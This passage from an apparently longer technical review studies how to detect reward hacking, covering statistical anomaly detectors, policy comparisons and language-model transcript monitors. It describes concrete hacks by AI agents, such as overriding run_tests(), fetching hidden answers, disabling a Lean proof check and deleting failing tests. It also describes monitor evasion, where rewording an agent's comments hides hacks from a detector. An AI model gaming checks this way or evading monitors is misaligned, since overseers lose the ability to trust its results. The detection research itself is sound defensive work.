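Another possible explanation is that the study calculated precision and recall separately for hacks and honest episodes, then averaged each across the two groups, as common software allows. If so, the isolation forest caught only about 37 percent of the hacks, with a precision of about 56 percent and an F1 of 0.44. Neither explanation accounts for the ratio threshold's figures.

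Akter and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 18 percent. If 21.3 percent of the episodes are hacks, the ensemble's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of 6.1 percent. If half are hacks, the implied rate is 22.5 percent, which is closer to the reported figure but still doesn't match it. The published numbers alone aren't enough to tell which of them is wrong.

### Code, data and replication

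The labelled episodes would settle most of these questions, but they are hard to find. Shihab and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all their algorithms and datasets were publicly available. According to the revised version, the labelled episodes are being released, but the code will follow once the paper is accepted. The publication page for Akter and colleagues has the paper and a checklist but no code or data. There doesn't appear to be a public repository or a replication by another group.

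Anyone replicating the study from the text would have to guess at important details. Two of the isolation forest's ten features are unnamed, and it's unclear how the exploit rule combines its median bounds with its fences. The specification-gaming detector supposedly measures a KL divergence from a median ratio, which is a single number, but KL divergence compares two probability distributions. DQN and Rainbow normally choose from a fixed list of actions, while the MuJoCo robots need continuous motor commands, and Shihab and colleagues don't explain how they made the two work together. The instructions to the annotators are also missing. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* submitted with the paper, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) answer "no" when asked whether they reported the full text of the instructions.

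## Experiments that compare whole policies or watch for changed environments

The Iowa State detectors checked one episode at a time. Older research evaluates a whole policy by comparing its choices with those of a trusted policy. Other research tests whether the environment has changed since training, and one of the detectors from that work, DEXTER, consists of isolation forests.

### Sudden drops in true reward

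The idea of treating reward hacking as an anomaly-detection problem goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments:

- road traffic, where the agent drives some of the cars;
- a COVID epidemic, where it tightens or loosens restrictions;
- type 1 diabetes, where it sets a patient's insulin doses;
- the Atari game Riverraid, where it flies a plane over a river.

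They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network. With five of the nine, greater capability led to a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks merge their cars onto a highway, which slows the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size keep their cars stopped on the ramp. The average speed rises because the highway traffic moves faster, but the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

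Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would have given little warning of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the tasks they checked, including some where the agents hacked.

### Scoring a policy against a trusted one

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, Polynomaly, from 74 policies trained on four traffic tasks and one COVID task. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and they left out ambiguous cases. The detector gets an unknown policy and a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable but not the best possible. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because these had done reasonably well without hacking.

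The detector runs the unknown policy several times. At regular intervals, it takes the situation that the unknown policy has reached and works out how likely each policy would be to choose each action there. It then measures the distance between these two probability distributions, P and Q. One of the measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over the possible actions. Another is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The policy's anomaly score is either the mean of these distances or their range, the largest minus the smallest. The true reward plays no part in the score.

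Whether a detector uses the mean or the range of the divergence can change which policy it ranks as more anomalous. Suppose the trusted COVID policy has a 10 percent chance of tightening restrictions on any day, a 10 percent chance of loosening them and an 80 percent chance of leaving them alone. One unknown policy behaves identically on 195 days out of 200, but on the other five it has an 80 percent chance of tightening and a 10 percent chance of leaving restrictions alone. The divergence is 0.31 on those five days, so the mean is 0.008 and the range is 0.31. A second policy has a 20 percent chance of tightening and a 70 percent chance of leaving restrictions alone every day, so its mean is 0.010 and its range is 0. The second policy is therefore more anomalous by the mean but less anomalous by the range.

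The next table shows results for two of the three detectors. The F1 column gives the best F1 from any of the three, and the last column gives the F1 of flagging every policy, calculated from the number of problematic policies.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | AUC, mean Jensen-Shannon | AUC, range of Hellinger | Best F1 | F1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
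| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The third detector, the mean Hellinger distance, did about as well as the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence on traffic and had an AUC of 0.60 on COVID. Each of the three detectors had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task. On COVID, the range did far better than either mean, perhaps because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly on a few decisive days. But a user without labels could not know which score to use.

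The F1 values are inflated because Pan and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the labelled policies. In the first task, even the best detector did no better than flagging every policy. The samples are also tiny. The first task has only three acceptable policies, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by a third.

### What a policy-level verdict needs

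A detector that judges a whole policy has an advantage because it can average over many episodes. Suppose the scores of hacking and honest episodes follow normal distributions with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart. Comparing a single episode from each policy then gives an AUC of 0.76. Averaging five episodes from each raises the AUC to 0.94, and averaging 32 raises it above 0.999.

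But averaging removes only the chance variation between episodes. Pan and colleagues ran each COVID policy 32 times for 200 simulated days, which gave them 6,400 comparisons, and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence still did worse than guessing. More episodes can't help if the acceptable policies really differ from the trusted one as much as the problematic policies do. Averaging also hides rare hacks. METR found a hacking rate of 0.7 percent on HCAST. If a policy hacks in that share of its episodes, a sample of 32 episodes contains no hack about four times in five.

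The bigger drawback is that someone has to provide a trusted policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training language models with automatic checkers, explains why some outside information of this kind is necessary. Even if a monitor sees every prompt, response, reward and update, that record may fit two accounts of which responses are correct, one in which the model is hacking and one in which it isn't. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training record and the monitor's output are also the same. The monitor's detection rate in the first case therefore equals its false alarm rate in the second. It can't guarantee detection, although it may still work well in practice if hacks tend to leave recognisable traces.

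A trusted policy supplies some of the missing information, but a better policy also differs from it. In the game Riverraid, which isn't part of the benchmark, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, shot less and survived longer, which also raised their true reward. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. Both kinds of agent would differ from a small trusted network, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the distance alone which had improved.

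In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies with similar action distributions produced vastly different glucose levels. They had more success comparing how often policies reach each combination of situation and action. They used this comparison to restrain an agent during training, so their result isn't direct evidence about detection, but the same measure could replace the action distances in a detector.

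### DEXTER and noise that persists

In out-of-distribution detection, the policy usually stays fixed and the environment changes, for example because dirt gets on a robot's camera. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DEXTER for this problem. It treats each number in the agent's observations, such as a joint's angle, as a separate time series:

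1. Software cuts each series into windows of ten steps.
2. A program called tsfresh summarises each window in 794 features, including extremes, the number of peaks and autocorrelations at several delays.
3. An isolation forest for each series learns from windows recorded in the training environment.
4. During use, each forest scores the latest window, and DEXTER averages the scores.

A variant called DEXTER+C keeps a running total of how far each new score is above or below the usual average, and sets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. It alerts when the total passes a limit chosen so that about 1 percent of normal episodes would trigger a false alarm.

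Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on noise that changes its pattern but not its strength. At first, the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. At a random moment, it starts to depend on earlier noise, so a sensor reading that is too high tends to stay too high.

A detector that checks readings one at a time will miss this change. Suppose the noise keeps a standard deviation of 1 while the correlation between neighbouring values jumps from 0 to 0.95. Each reading still comes from the same distribution, so none looks unusual by itself. But the standard deviation of a ten-step average rises from 0.32 to 0.92, because correlated errors cancel much less than independent ones.

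Detectors that predict one step ahead can also miss a change in the noise. PEDM, DEXTER's main competitor, learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and flags large errors. If the true state never changes and the noise in training is independent, the best prediction is always the average, so the errors have the same spread before and after the noise changes. In the scenario with these conditions, PEDM's AUC was 0.51 and 0.50, while DEXTER's was 0.89 and 0.83.

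The table gives AUCs averaged across individual settings. OCD and Chan's detector are statistical methods for finding when a data stream changes.

| What changes | Settings | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern, constant state | 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Noise pattern in the observations | 18 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Noise pattern in the state itself | 12 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
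| Minor faults, such as a changed body mass | 10 | 0.74 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Severe faults of the same kinds | 10 | 0.65 | 0.93 | – | – |

One exception supports the explanation. PEDM's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.87 when neighbouring noise values in a simulated robot arm's observations were correlated. It fell to about 0.50 when each noise value depended only on the one two steps earlier, because neighbouring values were again unrelated.

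DEXTER did worse than PEDM on severe faults. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this because DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data, and they suggest combining the two detectors.

### Later tests of the same idea

DEXTER may not need most of its features. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept the isolation forests but reduced the 794 features to two: the mean of the window and a measure of how close its last value is to the others. Across 24 of the noise settings, the average AUC rose from about 0.75 to 0.82, and training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. DEEDEE was slightly worse than DEXTER on the older fault tests, and it used 100 additional episodes to tune an extra setting. Still, the result fits the earlier calculation that irrelevant features weaken an isolation forest.

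Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why two features that don't explicitly measure autocorrelation detect correlated noise, but the noise example suggests a reason. The second feature depends on the sum of squared differences between the last value and the nine before it. That sum averages 18 for independent noise and only about 4 when the correlation is 0.95, so both features respond strongly to the change.

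In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found a flaw in how researchers often test such detectors. If an anomaly always starts partway through an episode, a detector whose score simply rises with time will seem to find it. They therefore compared each score with the score from a normal episode at the same step. PEDM then had the best average AUC across nine kinds of anomaly, at 0.87. Delayed observations remained hard to detect, with a best AUC of 0.70, because each one is an ordinary observation that arrives late. Tests of reward-hack detectors could have the same flaw, since hacks often appear late in training, when honest episodes also differ from early ones.

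*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested DEXTER with 15 detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies in each. DEXTER had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.958 for the best detector, which also models how observations follow from actions. A simpler detector that used a few window statistics and no isolation forest reached 0.898. DEXTER took an average of 46 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 12.5 for PEDM. It also did worse than PEDM on the weakest anomalies, the reverse of what Nasvytis and colleagues had found for minor faults. The two studies used different anomalies, so DEXTER's advantage in the earlier study may be specific to persistent noise.

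Saxena and Scheinker (2026) act on such an alarm in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*. They simulated a particle accelerator in which a learned policy sets the magnets. When the beam looks too different from the training data, the system switches to a slower controller that doesn't depend on that data.

### What DEXTER can say about reward hacking

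These experiments with changed environments did not test for reward hacking. The isolation forest of Akter and colleagues uses rewards but not observations. DEXTER does the reverse, so it would miss a fault in the scoring if the agent exploited it without changing what it observes. When Mittag and colleagues altered only the rewards, the scores of all 15 detectors stayed the same. A separate detector that kept a running total of deviations in the reward reached an AUC of 0.96 when the change was large.

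DEXTER might catch a hack that does change the observations. In CoastRunners, the lagoon and the targets stay the same, but a circling boat produces a different series of positions from a racing one. Someone could train DEXTER on honest races and use it to score later policies. The published tests don't show how well that would work, because they kept the policy fixed while the environment changed. DEXTER also uses a separate forest for each series, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a normal speed in a place where honest boats always slow down.

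The tests do support using features of short windows to detect hacks that appear as patterns over time. However, Wang and colleagues argue that classical anomaly detection based on simple measures, such as how often an agent visits each state, is inadequate for large language models. They think detectors for these models must analyse the meaning of the text and the model's internal states.

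## Language models: outlying representations and unusual transcripts

Many tasks for language models have pass/fail rewards, so a hacked pass earns as much as an honest one. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task in which the agent has to group telecom records that refer to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that worked out the groups from the data files it had. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both runs earned a reward of 1.00, and the second agent's output was correct, so a stricter test of the output wouldn't have exposed the hack.

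Among passes, then, any detector that uses only the reward has an AUC of 0.5. Including failures in the test can raise the AUC even though the detector still can't tell hacked passes from honest ones. Suppose every hack passes and honest agents pass half the time. A detector that ranks passes above failures will place each hack above the half of honest episodes that failed and tie it with the rest, for an AUC of 0.75. To show that a detector recognises hacking and not just success, a test has to compare hacked passes with honest ones, using something other than the reward, such as the text, the agent's actions or a neural network's activations.

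### Outliers inside a reward model

Developers often train chat models against a reward model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Its scores vary continuously, but a high score doesn't show why a response received it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* therefore examines the list of numbers from which the reward model computes the score. Its method, InfoRM, needs data on people's preferences between responses but no labelled examples of reward hacking.

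An InfoRM reward model has two parts. For each response, an encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers, and draws a vector s from the normal distribution that they define. A decoder then turns s into the reward r. For each pair of responses, training maximises

ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − β(KL₁ + KL₂),

where r₁ is the reward of the response that people preferred, r₂ is the reward of the other and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each KL term measures how far the response's distribution is from a standard normal one, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate.

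The first part of the formula favours reward models that rank responses as people do, and the second penalises information. A coordinate that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response adds no penalty, but it carries no information. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3 before multiplication by β. With β at 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments, training should keep such a coordinate only if it helps predict preferences. Ideally, this removes incidental features such as length. People often like detailed answers, and an ordinary reward model can learn to reward length instead of detail.

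The reference set consists of responses from the language model before reinforcement learning. Software computes their average vector μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It then calculates how far a new response lies from the reference set, using the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because a high value on one coordinate rarely occurs with a low value on the other. Mahalanobis distance therefore detects unusual combinations of ordinary values, which a standard isolation forest can miss.

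If the reference vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates. The method uses this distribution to compute a p-value for each response and flags those below 0.01. With 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168. The share of responses flagged, which the researchers call MOP, should be about 1 percent if nothing has changed. Like the policy-level distances in the Polynomaly benchmark, the method needs a trusted earlier policy.

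The researchers tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and on prompts from 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to identify the reward hacks. They report that in all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the hacks were outliers, with much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal responses. They also tracked the share of outliers during training, on all 15 datasets for Llama2 and on three for the other models. With an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low early on and then rose sharply.

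The result depended on both the representation and the distance measure. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacks. In InfoRM's representation, hacks and normal responses overlapped heavily under straight-line distance, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, was close to zero for almost all responses.

### How much the outlier share can tell

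This evidence consists mainly of plots. The researchers don't appear to report the precision or recall of the 0.01 cut-off against GPT-4's labels, so it's unclear how many of the flags were correct.

The cut-off also relies on a normal distribution, which the researchers partly impose. According to a footnote, they keep only samples whose Mahalanobis distance places them within a high-probability region. This could cause false alarms if honest responses vary more than a normal distribution allows. Suppose that one honest response in ten answers an unusual kind of prompt, and that these responses have 1.5 times the usual spread in each of 128 coordinates. The filter would remove nearly all of them from the reference set, and the cut-off would then flag nearly all similar responses later. The outlier share would be about 11 percent without any hacking. The measured outlier share was low early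 in training, which suggests that nothing so severe happened in these experiments. A user could avoid the assumption by setting the cut-off at the 99th percentile of distances for fresh, unfiltered responses from the earlier model.

In another footnote, the researchers mention an extra mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacks easier to distinguish as outliers. Results might be weaker without it.

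GPT-4's labels cover only some kinds of hacking. The prompt gave it a query and a response and told it to look for three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. The prompt didn't include the reward, so a repetitive response counts as a hack even if the reward model scored it poorly, and a fluent but false answer with a high reward might not count. All three faults are also easy to spot. The agreement between labels and outliers is therefore good evidence that the method detects familiar chat-model failures, but weak evidence that it detects subtle or new hacks.

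Harmless changes could also raise the share, since training is meant to change the responses. Under the normal assumption with 128 coordinates, a shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate would raise the outlier share from 1 percent to about 33 percent. If the average response stayed the same but the standard deviation of every coordinate grew by 10 percent, the share would be about 24 percent. The method is much less sensitive to a large change in a single coordinate than to these small changes in all of them. A hack that moved only one coordinate would have to move it by more than six standard deviations for the cut-off to catch it half the time.

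The plots are somewhat reassuring, because training also changed the responses that GPT-4 labeled normal, and those mostly stayed close to the reference set. But the researchers don't appear to have tested a large change that they knew was harmless, such as training the model to answer in a new format. Until someone does, a rising share is better evidence that responses have changed than that they have become worse.

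The researchers also used the Mahalanobis distance during training, subtracting a multiple of it from each response's reward. The outlier share stayed low, but this isn't independent evidence that hacking stopped, because training penalized the same distance that the share is based on. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting model's responses to those of models trained without the penalty, which is a better sign. In another experiment, the researchers used the outlier share to decide when to stop training with an ordinary reward model. On the two datasets tested, this gave better responses than the usual KL penalty. Deciding when to stop requires only that the share rise at about the right time, so the method can be useful for this even if many individual flags are wrong.

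### The odd one out among ten transcripts

A language model can also look for unusual episodes by reading them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this with TRACE, a collection of 517 transcripts of coding sessions, averaging 26 messages each. Of these, 249 contain no reward hacking. The hacks in the rest cover 54 techniques, including deleting a failing test and copying a solution found online.

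Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the realistic but fictional transcripts in TRACE, including the tool output. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth. Deshpande and colleagues tried to make the honest transcripts take some effort to recognise as honest. This makes TRACE a hard test of reading transcripts, but no agent earned a reward in any of these sessions, so the collection can't show how real hacks differ from real honest work.

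Deshpande and colleagues gave six language models the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45 percent on single transcripts and 63 percent on groups. Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63 percent as the share of hacks detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1, the average of the F1 for finding hacks and the F1 for recognising honest transcripts. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent on TRACE's mix of transcripts. A detector with no false alarms would score 45 percent if it found only one hack in eight, and 63 percent if it found about 35 percent of them. False alarms were probably uncommon, since only 3.5 percent of the honest transcripts were wrongly flagged by all three of the best models, so GPT-5.2's recall may have been far below 63 percent.

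Grouping may have helped partly by making the models more likely to flag transcripts. On single transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but missed nearly all the hacks. In groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points. A detector that flags so few transcripts can gain a lot just by lowering its threshold, even if it gets no better at telling hacks from honest work. An AUC would separate the two explanations because, unlike this score, it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

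Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of honest transcripts in a group from 25 to 90 percent, so a group of ten could have seven or eight hacks or only one. As the honest share rose, every model improved on a second score, the match rate, which measures how well the model's description of a detected hack fits the labelled technique. The paper shows the values only in a graph. One would expect this improvement if honest examples make a hack stand out, but the match rate covers only detected hacks and doesn't establish how many more the models found.

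The method that Deshpande and colleagues call anomaly detection is very different from an isolation forest because it has no feature vector, reference set or anomaly score. They explain to the model what reward hacking is, give examples such as modifying tests and hardcoding outputs, and ask it to compare the transcripts and identify the outliers that are hacking. The model can therefore recognise a deleted test as cheating even if every transcript in the group contains one, whereas an isolation forest would find nothing unusual. The gain from grouping is therefore not evidence that a purely statistical detector would work on these transcripts.

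TRACE's groups also differ from those in training. Deshpande and colleagues modelled them on GRPO, a training method that samples several attempts at one task and compares their rewards. But they had asked for an original scenario each time, so each group apparently mixes unrelated tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task might be easier, since the tasks wouldn't differ, but it might be harder if most of the attempts used the same hack.

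The language models were fairly good at describing hacks that leave an obvious mark in the code, such as altered tests, with match rates between 0.6 and 0.95. For hacks that depend on the intent of the task, such as taking an answer from a source that was off limits, match rates were between 0 and 0.4. The models also tended to accept a session as honest when the user in the transcript was satisfied with the result, and to dismiss degenerate solutions as poor engineering.

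### Reading transcripts one at a time

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected hacks that agents carried out. Of 1,860 command-line tasks, they found 331 that agents could pass without doing what the task intended. The collection has 3,632 hacked runs and 2,352 honest ones from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The most common exploit was a program that passed all the tests but had no real logic. Every run in the comparison passed its tests, so a detector that used only the reward would have an AUC of 0.5.

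GPT-5.4 read each transcript and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Bercovich and colleagues tried three versions of the hacked transcripts and measured recall at a false positive rate of 5 percent:

| What the detector could read | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 82% |
| The agent's comments, rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Only commands, other tool calls and their output | 0.92 | 44% |

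Recall almost halved when the agent's comments were missing, which suggests that the detector often relied on what the agent wrote about its intentions. The AUC barely reflects the drop because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

The figures in the first row are probably too optimistic. To produce the hacks, Bercovich and colleagues instructed agents to look for ways around the tests, and the full transcripts still contained this instruction. The agents in the honest runs didn't receive it, so a detector could do well by detecting the instruction. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, report that a classifier based only on which words occurred in an agent's first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4. Rewriting the comments only partly helped. Belenky and colleagues found that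 34 percent of the rewritten transcripts still referred to the agent's assignment, for example by calling it a "Red Team" agent, and removed those transcripts.

They then trained a small neural network on the remaining transcripts. It has about 14 million parameters, runs on a laptop and costs perhaps a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as GPT-5.4. It turns each transcript into 128 numbers and learns to place two transcripts far apart if they differ in three labels: whether the agent got the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its instructions were to hack. A simple classifier then learns to recognise hacks from these numbers. Every stage of this detector depends on labels that an unsupervised method wouldn't have.

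On 690 transcripts from tasks excluded from its training data, the detector had an AUC of 0.947 and a recall of 83 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent. These transcripts include 248 runs in which agents were instructed to hack but didn't succeed, and instead either solved the task properly or failed it. Without these runs, the detector's recall rose to 91 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.4 on the same transcripts.

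Those 248 runs show how much a false positive rate depends on the choice of honest examples. GPT-5.4 gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for honest agents without the instruction. Belenky and colleagues left them out of GPT-5.4's test because they thought such transcripts deserved suspicion. Some of the failed runs may be attempts to cheat that didn't work. But for someone who wants to know whether a reward was legitimate, flagging an agent that solved the task properly is a false alarm. GPT-5.4's false positive rate of 5 percent therefore applies only to honest agents that weren't instructed to cheat.

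Like GPT-5.4, the small network relied heavily on the agent's comments. When Belenky and colleagues removed them, its AUC fell to 0.62 and its recall to 9 percent. In their cleaned collection, every hack earned the reward and about a quarter of the other runs didn't, so a detector using only the reward would have an AUC of about 0.63. A second network they trained without comments reached an AUC of 0.76 and a recall of 23 percent. It responded most to commands that looked for the checking program or secrets, and it missed hacks that began with the same file listings and searches as honest work.

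An agent could also evade the detector by changing what it writes. Belenky and colleagues had another model rewrite the comments of 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, and the detector then missed seven of them. In another test, on a short artificial sequence of tokens, changing one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877.

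### Many sources and evidence from outside the transcript

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, brought 11 public datasets into one format and tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The models judged one example at a time and had no extra training for the task. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUC, at 0.962. With the threshold fixed at a hack probability of 0.5, false positive rates ranged from 2.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 percent for GPT-5 Nano. A user would therefore have to adjust the threshold for each model.

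Results were weaker on long transcripts, despite the high average. Two of the sources, TRACE and METR's collection MALT, consist of multi-turn sessions in which agents use tools, while many of the other examples are single responses to a prompt. For four of the strongest models, recall on these two sources was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the others, and accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that length or tool use may not be the cause, because the sources also differ in other ways, including the tasks and the kinds of hack. They also point out that a detector can raise its AUC over all sources by ranking easy hacks from one source above easy honest examples from another.

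Zheng, Di and colleagues argue that even a complete transcript can leave out decisive facts. It may show the commands an agent ran but not which files the scoring program later read. Their system, BenchShield, records such events in the software that runs the test. It also needs a description of what the agent may read, change and submit in each task. When an event's meaning is unclear, BenchShield passes the relevant evidence to a language model.

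In one of their examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. The agent submitted a file that switched off the essential check and then gave an invalid proof of the theorem. The scoring program rebuilt the project in a separate environment, found no error and awarded full marks. BenchShield can report that something under the agent's control changed how the scoring worked. This doesn't depend on the episode being unusual, so it could keep working even if every agent used the trick.

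The test of BenchShield used 456 runs that people had judged, selected from more than 31,000 public ones. In 96 percent of them, BenchShield was right about whether the agent had hacked, compared with 36 percent for a detector that saw only the transcript. But 69 percent of the runs contained hacking, so flagging every run would have been right 69 percent of the time if the only possible answers were "hack" and "honest". The transcript-only detector was therefore a very weak competitor, at least on this measure, and the gap probably exaggerates the value of the extra evidence. Other detectors that read transcripts did much better on other collections.

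### Why the recall figures are not comparable

The next table compares the results. The recall for Gemini is calculated as if exactly half of the examples were hacks, but Quan and colleagues balanced their data only approximately. The limits for BenchShield are based on the assumptions that its accuracy covers all 456 runs and that every error was either a missed hack or a false alarm.

| Detector | Examples | False positive rate | Recall |
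|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, rewritten comments | Terminal Wrench | 5% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, no comments | Terminal Wrench | 5% | 44% |
| Small network, rewritten comments | Terminal Wrench, cleaned | 5% | 83% |
| Small network, trained without comments | Terminal Wrench, cleaned | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Six sources in RH-Detect | 2.2% | About 89% |
| BenchShield | 456 judged runs | At most 13% | At least 94% |

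TRACE isn't in the table because neither recall nor the false positive rate can be calculated from a macro F1 alone. InfoRM's cut-off is chosen to give a false positive rate of 1 percent, but there is no corresponding recall figure.

Ranking the detectors by the last column would be a mistake, because their test data and thresholds differ. The hacks in Terminal Wrench came from agents instructed to cheat, while BenchShield's collection mixes spontaneous and prompted hacks. The honest examples differ even more, and the change in GPT-5.4's results when 248 runs were added shows how much they matter. Quan and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, whereas setting a threshold for a false positive rate of exactly 5 percent requires transcripts known to be honest, which a user may not have.

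At the 0.7 percent hacking rate of METR's HCAST tasks, a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate and 82 percent recall would be correct in only one of every ten flags. With 44 percent recall, it would be correct in one of every 17.

None of these studies appears to have run an isolation forest, a quartile fence or a MAD rule on its transcripts, so they offer no direct comparison with the statistical detectors. The closest experiment is an abandoned one by Belenky and colleagues, who clustered the transcripts by the numbers from an early version of their network and compared the clusters with the hack labels. The agreement was 0.054, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But clustering looks for groups rather than isolated points, and that version of the network had its own faults, so the result is weak evidence of how an isolation forest would perform.

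The missing comparison would need a different mix of transcripts, because hacks make up 52 percent of TRACE, 61 percent of the main Terminal Wrench comparison and 69 percent of the BenchShield runs. An isolation forest would need either a reference set of honest runs or a sample with most of the hacks removed.

An isolation forest would also need features. Counts of steps, commands and files opened are easy to compute, and a count of attempts to read the checking program would probably help. But someone would choose that last feature because they already knew how agents cheat, which gives up part of the advantage of anomaly detection. The network that Belenky and colleagues trained without comments learned from thousands of labelled examples, and it still found only 23 percent of hacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent. GPT-5.4 found 44 percent from similar evidence, so the commands contain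 more information than the network used. An isolation forest with a few simple counts and no labels would probably struggle to match either.

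## Training runs in which hacking becomes common

The transcripts in the last section came from fixed collections, where the share of hacks doesn't change. During training, hacks can go from almost none of the episodes to nearly all of them within a few hundred steps, so a detector that works early in such a run may be useless by the end.

### How a rare hack spreads

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent hacking, follows a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as it learns to solve programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. Because of a deliberate flaw in the setup, the model can write its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers. Each training step used 256 episodes, so at that rate a hack would appear about once every four steps. Within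 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. After 200 steps, the model hacked about 79 percent of the test problems.

The training method, GRPO, had the model attempt each problem 16 times. It weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If 15 attempts fail and one hack earns full marks, the hack's weight is √15, or about 3.9, by the earlier formula √((1 − p)/p). GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces attempts whose rewards would be flagged as outliers by a rule based on standard deviations. If eight of the other 15 attempts are correct, the hack's weight drops to about 0.9, and each correct solution gets the same weight.

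*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write GPU kernels, describes the first situation. When a model couldn't write a correct kernel, its hacks were probably the only attempts to earn a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. A stronger base model was part of the remedy. Easier problems should help for the same reason. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this with the run_tests() flaw. All ten unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

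### Frozen and refreshed reference sets

An invented run shows what happens to a detector as hacking spreads. Each step has 256 episodes. At first 0.09 percent are hacks, and the ratio of hacks to honest episodes grows by 10 percent per step. Honest episodes also change as the agent learns, which raises their anomaly scores by 0.02 standard deviations per step. The honest scores are normally distributed, and every hack scores above every honest episode.

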